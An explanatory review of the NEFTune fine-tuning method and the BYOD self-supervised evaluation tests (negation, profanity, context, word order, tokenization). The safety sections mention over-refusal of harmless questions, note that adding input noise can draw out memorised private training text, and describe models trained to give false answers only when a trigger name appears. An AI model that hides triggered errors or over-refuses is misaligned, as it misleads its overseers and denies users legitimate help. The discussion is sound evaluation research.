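According to the project's GitHub page, by Jain and colleagues, NEFTune was in two widely used training tools from the company Hugging Face, TRL and Trainer, by 17 October 2023, within days of the preprint. Ludwig, another training tool, added it on 25 November. NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel library also includes it, with α set to 5 by default. The library's documentation page for the feature, *nemo_automodel.components.training.neftune*, describes its purpose as improving generalization without extra computing or data.

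This spread mainly shows that NEFTune is easy to add. The sample code is about a dozen lines long, and a library's maintainers lose little by offering an option that users can ignore. We can't infer from its presence in a library how many people turn it on or whether their models improve. The models in the Jain, Zhao and Yadav experiments all date from 2023 or earlier, so anyone training a newer model would need to run their own comparison, ideally with answers of similar length.

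### Safety

In the paper's ethics statement, Jain and colleagues say that they did not rigorously evaluate NEFTune's effect on toxicity or on a model's refusal to give harmful answers. The win rates cannot substitute for that evaluation because, according to tatsu-lab's documentation for *AlpacaEval*, the benchmark does not measure the risks a model could cause.

The concern is greatest for LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had already trained to avoid harmful output. Jain and colleagues note that their further training may have weakened this ability. They could have checked, because they had the original model, a version with ordinary further training, and a version further trained with NEFTune. Comparing refusals in the first two would show the effect of further training, and comparing the last two would show the effect of NEFTune's noise, but the paper reports only the models' win rates.

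Noise could strengthen or weaken a model's refusals. If it helps a model keep more of its earlier behaviour, as Jain and colleagues suggest, it might preserve the refusals that LLaMA-2-Chat had already learned. In a model with no safety training, it might instead preserve the behaviour learned from web text, which the fine-tuning was supposed to replace.

Nor should anyone expect NEFTune to protect a model from attack, even though it trains on disturbed inputs. Random noise and a deliberate attack differ greatly in their effect. A 64-token text in LLaMA-2-7B has 64 × 4,096 = 262,144 embedding entries. Only some combinations of changes to those entries raise the model's loss much, and random changes mostly cancel out. For changes small enough that the loss responds in proportion,

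effect of the worst change ÷ typical effect of random noise of the same length ≈ √(number of entries)

Here the square root is 512, so an attacker who can alter the embeddings and calculate the worst direction could match the typical effect of NEFTune's noise with a change about 512 times smaller.

Training on random noise does little to protect a model against changes in that direction. The curvature formula in the previous section shows that the slope of the loss cancels out when averaged over noise, so the training does not directly penalise the steep slopes an attacker looks for. FreeLB does search for harmful changes during training. NEFTune's higher win rate on AlpacaEval does not show which method makes a model harder to attack, because AlpacaEval includes no such search.

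Most people who attack a chatbot can change the words of a prompt but not its embeddings directly. Changing even one word usually moves an embedding further than NEFTune's noise does. NEFTune training therefore exposes the model to slightly noisy versions of the same text, but to almost no different wording, let alone prompts designed to get round its safety training.

Some defences run a finished model several times on randomly altered copies of an input and take a majority vote, so that an attack has to work on most of the copies. Evidence for those defences does not apply to NEFTune, which adds noise only during training.

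In the copying experiment described earlier, the finished NEFTune model reproduced much more of its training text when its input was noisy. A lack of copying in ordinary use therefore doesn't show that private records used for fine-tuning are safe, because anyone with a copy of the model can add the noise back.

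## How Bring Your Own Data tests a model without labels

BYOD replaces human labels with a rule for changing text. The tester takes any collection of text, such as Wikipedia or a company's chat logs, and alters every passage by the same rule. The model processes both versions of each passage, and software measures how much the output changes and averages the differences:

sensitivity score = average of D(f(x), f(x′)) over all pairs of passages

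Here x is the original passage, x′ is the altered one, f(x) is the model's output and D is a measure of difference. The output can be a log-perplexity, a list of probabilities for the next token, or generated text.

Nobody has to mark answers, because the rule implies how a good model should react. The model should assign a lower probability to a true statement when "not" is added, and its output should stay the same when the same text is split into different tokens. Earlier test suites such as HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, also introduced changes such as misspellings, but they did so in questions with known answers. Jain and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of writing such questions and the risk of benchmark contamination. They also wanted developers to be able to test a model on the kind of text it will process in use. For example, a law firm can learn little about how well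 a model handles contracts from its score on general knowledge questions.

Saha and his coauthors built five tests and ran them on Wikipedia text to compare the results with existing benchmarks. On workstation graphics cards, most of the tests took less than 30 minutes per model for 1,000 examples.

| Test | Change to the text | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Insert "not" | High |
| Profanity | Add swear words at the end | Low |
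| Context | Replace the two preceding sentences | High |
| Word order | Swap two words | High |
| Tokenization | Split the same text into different tokens | Low |

### The negation test

The software inserts "not" after the first "is", "was" or "were" in a sentence, unless the sentence is already negative. It then subtracts the original sentence's log-perplexity from the altered sentence's. A positive difference means that the false version is less likely under the model. Jain and colleagues read 100 altered sentences and found that all were grammatical and contradicted the originals.

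Part of the rise may have nothing to do with knowledge, because "not" can be an unlikely word at that point whatever the facts are. To allow for this, Jain and colleagues make the same change to neutral text, such as passages from books, where most sentences have no clear truth value. They subtract the average size of the change there:

normalised score = average rise on factual sentences − average size of the change on neutral sentences

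Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Sentence | Log-perplexity before | Log-perplexity after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April is the fourth month of the year. | 2.10 | 2.45 | +0.35 |
| Paris is the capital of France. | 1.80 | 2.25 | +0.45 |
| A sterlet is a small sturgeon. | 3.60 | 3.55 | −0.05 |
| The door was open. (neutral) | 2.90 | 3.05 | +0.15 |
| She was tired. (neutral) | 3.10 | 3.05 | −0.05 |

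Log-perplexity rises by an average of 0.25 for the factual sentences. It changes by an average of 0.10 for the neutral ones, ignoring signs, so the normalised score is 0.15. Jain and colleagues also report how often log-perplexity falls after a negation. Here it falls for one in three factual sentences, a figure that a few extreme values cannot distort.

The correction is harsh because it ignores the signs of the changes on neutral text. If a model knows no facts and "not" moves its log-perplexity up or down by 0.10 at random, its average rise on factual sentences will be about zero, but its normalised score will be about −0.10.

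### How well it matches TriviaQA

Jain and colleagues ran the negation test on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with 27 models, from the small GPT-2 to OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003, and compared the scores with accuracy on the TriviaQA benchmark. Models that answered more questions correctly generally had higher sensitivity scores, and the relationship roughly followed a square-root curve. Normalising improved the fit, especially for instruction-tuned models.

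The preprint calls its correlations with human-labelled benchmarks strong but gives no correlation coefficients in its text or captions. Larger models also tend to do better on both the negation test and the benchmarks, so the two scores could rise together even if the negation test measured general language skill rather than knowledge. Comparing many models of the same size would be a stricter check.

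*PRobELM* (Yuan, Chamoun and colleagues, 2024; abstract in the dataset *COLM2024 papers*) tests a related ability, ranking plausible scenarios above less plausible ones. Across ten models, performance on this task did not directly correlate with factual accuracy, so the link with knowledge was looser than in BYOD. The scenarios include things that are likely but not yet known, so this result does not contradict BYOD's, but it suggests caution about inferring what a model knows from the probabilities it assigns.

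Two models were far from the general trend. Cohere's instruction-tuned model, Command, had a low sensitivity score given its TriviaQA accuracy, while Text-Ada-001, OpenAI's smallest instruction-tuned model, had a high one. To find out why, Jain and colleagues added "not" directly to the TriviaQA questions. Command rarely changed its answer. For example, it answered "Fish" both when asked what type of creature a sterlet is and when asked what type it is not. Text-Ada-001 nearly always changed its answer.

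Jain and colleagues conclude that Command had memorised associations between topics and answers, and that this helps it on TriviaQA because the questions are so simple and uniform. That is a reasonable reading, but "A sterlet is not what type of creature?" is an odd question, and a model might sensibly treat the "not" as a typing error. Text-Davinci-003 also gave the same answer, sturgeon, with and without the "not".

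Text-Ada-001 had the opposite problem, in that its answers changed with the question but were still wrong. It described the sterlet as having "a spiny body and a long, sharp tongue", and after the negation it said that a sterlet is not a creature.

### The profanity test

A company with a chatbot on its website will want to know whether the chatbot swears back at rude customers. This test adds swear words to the end of a Wikipedia sentence, such as one about the footballer Lionel Messi, and has the model continue the text. The score is the share of continuations that contain a word from a public list of obscenities, minus the share of prompts that contain one (presumably before the swear words are added, since every altered prompt contains one). A second version measures how much the added swearing raises the average probability of a listed word coming next.

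Jain and colleagues compared both versions with ratings from the Perspective API, an online service that scores text for toxicity, and found close agreement. This is weaker support than it may seem, because swearing is one of the easiest kinds of toxicity for such a service to detect. One clear advantage of the word list is that it stays the same, while the service's scoring changes over time, which makes older results hard to compare with newer ones.

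The scores showed no relation to model size, and instruction fine-tuning made no difference on average across the six models examined. The training data seemed to matter more. WizardLM, trained on uncensored ChatGPT conversations, produced more profanity than a model trained on a filtered version of them.

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a much larger study by Devansh Jain, Kumar and colleagues, reached different conclusions. It tested more than 60 models on 425,000 prompts from the web in 17 languages and found that toxicity rose with model size and fell with instruction fine-tuning. Its prompts were natural text, while BYOD adds the same few words to encyclopaedia sentences. The openly available models BYOD tested also had at most about 7 billion parameters, so its finding of no effect may apply only to small models or to this trigger.

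This test is the most relevant of the five to alignment because it measures whether a model copies a user's abuse. Jain and colleagues suggest extending it to other behaviour that a model should not imitate, such as a user's tone. But the test uses a word list, which cannot detect a polite insult or instructions for hurting someone, and which flags harmless sentences that quote a swear word.

### Context, word order and tokenization

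The other three tests compare the model's predictions before and after a change, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two lists of next-token probabilities and M is their average,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ × Σ P log(P/M) + ½ × Σ Q log(Q/M)

where each sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and that their probabilities change from 90% and 10% to 50% and 50%. M is then 70% and 30%, and the divergence is about 0.10. Identical predictions give 0, and predictions with no overlap give 0.69, the maximum with natural logarithms.

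For the **context test**, the software takes three consecutive sentences and replaces the first two with random ones. In one example, two sentences about Irish boxing replace the start of a passage about an album of love songs. The score is the average divergence over the tokens of the unchanged third sentence. A high score is good because it shows the model was using the earlier sentences.

Models with higher scores also did better on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which a model must supply the last word of a story passage. People can guess the word from the whole passage but not from its last sentence alone. Larger models generally had higher scores, and instruction fine-tuning raised scores on average. But a high score does not prove that a model uses context well, since irrelevant sentences may simply disrupt its predictions.

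Jain and colleagues call this long-range sensitivity, but the range is only two sentences. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models built for long documents and found that only half still performed satisfactorily at 32,000 tokens. A good score on the BYOD test would not show whether a model can handle text of that length.

In the **word order test**, the software swaps two random words in a sentence, for example turning "would return to the franchise" into "would return PlayStation the franchise". It then compares the model's predictions for the token that follows each version. Jain and colleagues report the median over 5,000 sentences because a few very large values would distort the average. They treat a high score as good, since a model that ignores word order cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

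They knew of no suitable outside benchmark for the word order test, so they compared its results with those of their own context test. The two scores rose together, though the word order score levelled off. This is weak support, because both tests use the same measure of divergence and anything that distorts it could affect both. The choice of token is also questionable. When the sentence ends with a full stop, the test measures the model's prediction of how the next sentence will begin, which may depend little on the order of the words before it.

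A high score is not necessarily good in other languages either. Korean marks a word's role with a particle, so speakers can reorder words more freely. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Incomplete Syntax Influence Korean Language Model?* that Korean models handle this flexibility accurately.

The **tokenization test** changes how software splits a text into tokens without changing the text. It cuts the text after every fifth character, tokenizes each piece separately and joins the results. "Vision would return" becomes "Visio", "n wou", "ld re" and "turn". Similar breaks can occur when a user submits an unfinished word. A low score is good here because the words have not changed.

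Jain and colleagues compared the scores with the amount of computation used to train each model. Models trained with more computation generally had lower scores, and LLaMA and MPT, each trained on a trillion tokens, had the lowest. Meta's OPT models scored much higher than the trend would predict. They were trained on only 180 billion tokens, about half as many as GPT-2 or Pythia. Jain and colleagues suspect that models learn to handle odd splits from examples in their training data. This would explain the OPT scores, but the OPT models also differ from the rest in other ways, and no benchmark confirmed that a lower score means better answers to messy text.

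### What can distort the scores

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. A more confident model has lower entropy because it puts most of the probability on a few tokens. Jain and colleagues note that low entropy alone may lower a model's sensitivity scores. LLaMA had the lowest entropy of the models they measured, which may partly explain its low scores. They leave how to correct for entropy to future work.

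Very small models may hardly react to any change. Jain and colleagues suspect that this happened with GPT-2 small in the profanity test and Pythia-160M in the tokenization test. A low score is good in both tests, so an unresponsive model can look better than a capable one. Running all five tests together helps, because an unresponsive model should also score low on tests where a high score is good.

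The negation test works only on text that is mostly true. If a sentence is false, adding "not" may make it true, and a well-informed model's log-perplexity should then fall. Jain and colleagues expect the test to suit medical or legal textbooks better than fan fiction.

Memorisation is harder to deal with. Models usually train on Wikipedia, so a model may give a sentence a high probability because those exact words were in its training data. Any alteration would then raise the log-perplexity, whether or not the model had learned the fact. Testing on very recent text rules out memorisation, but it creates a problem for the negation test, because the training data can't include events such as a minister's resignation yesterday.

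The tests someone can run depend on how much of the model's output they can access. The negation test requires the probability of each token in the tester's own text, and the Jensen–Shannon tests require probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Only the version of the profanity test that counts words in continuations works when a service returns just text.

### Refusal, deception and attacks

None of the five tests includes a harmful request, so they don't measure whether a model refuses when it should. They don't measure needless refusals either. An, Zhu and colleagues (2024) generated harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito, and tested 20 models on them. They found a trade-off between avoiding needless refusals and resisting jailbreaks, which a profanity score could not reveal.

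BYOD would also probably miss a model that gives false answers only in particular circumstances. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2024), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" was in the prompt. Inserting "not" or swapping two words would not trigger these errors unless the text already contained the name. BYOD applies the same rule to every text, while an attacker can try many prompts and keep the ones that work.

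Newer methods can look for such behaviour without a fixed set of labelled questions. In one that Anthropic has described, an AI agent writes scenarios meant to draw out a chosen behaviour and plays the user, and a second model scores the conversation. This covers far more than BYOD does, but it relies on a judge, which Jain and colleagues were trying to avoid.

### Publication and related work

Jain and colleagues put "Self-Sensitivity" in the paper's conference title, which describes the measurements more directly than the preprint title does. The conference accepted 299 of 1,036 submissions, according to Paper Copilot's *COLM 2024 Venue Overview*.

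They also released the tests as a Python package. Its page, *Bring Your Own Data! Self-Supervised Evaluation for Large Language Models*, lists one function for each test and gives the version number as 0.3.0. The package supports only models in Hugging Face's format. It also requires specific library versions from 2023, so anyone testing a recent model would probably have to update the code first.

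Other researchers have used sensitivity to judge individual answers. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, found that a model's prediction is less likely to be correct if it changes when the prompt does, and built a method that withholds such predictions. Zhao, Yan and colleagues, in *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know*, ask a model the same question in different words and treat widely differing answers as a sign that it does not know the answer. Unlike in these studies, sensitivity is a good sign in BYOD's negation test, because adding "not" reverses the meaning, while rewording a question keeps it.

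Sensitivity is hard to measure partly because a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time. *Distribution-based sensitivity analysis for large language models* compares many outputs for each version of a prompt and tests whether the outputs differ between versions by more than chance. The method needs no token probabilities, so it works on models that BYOD mostly cannot test. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues examined seven models, including GPT and Gemini models, to see whether their reported sensitivity to rewording is a real weakness or a product of how researchers evaluate them.

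Altering a benchmark can also help reveal contamination, though the altered problems still need correct answers. In *EvoEval*, Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) turned existing programming problems into new ones and tested 51 models. Scores were on average 39.4% lower than on established benchmarks, and the models' ranking changed considerably. Some of the drop may be because the new problems were harder.

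Four of BYOD's authors, including both lead authors, later worked on LiveBench, a benchmark designed to limit contamination. Neel Jain's CV lists LiveBench as a 2025 conference paper.
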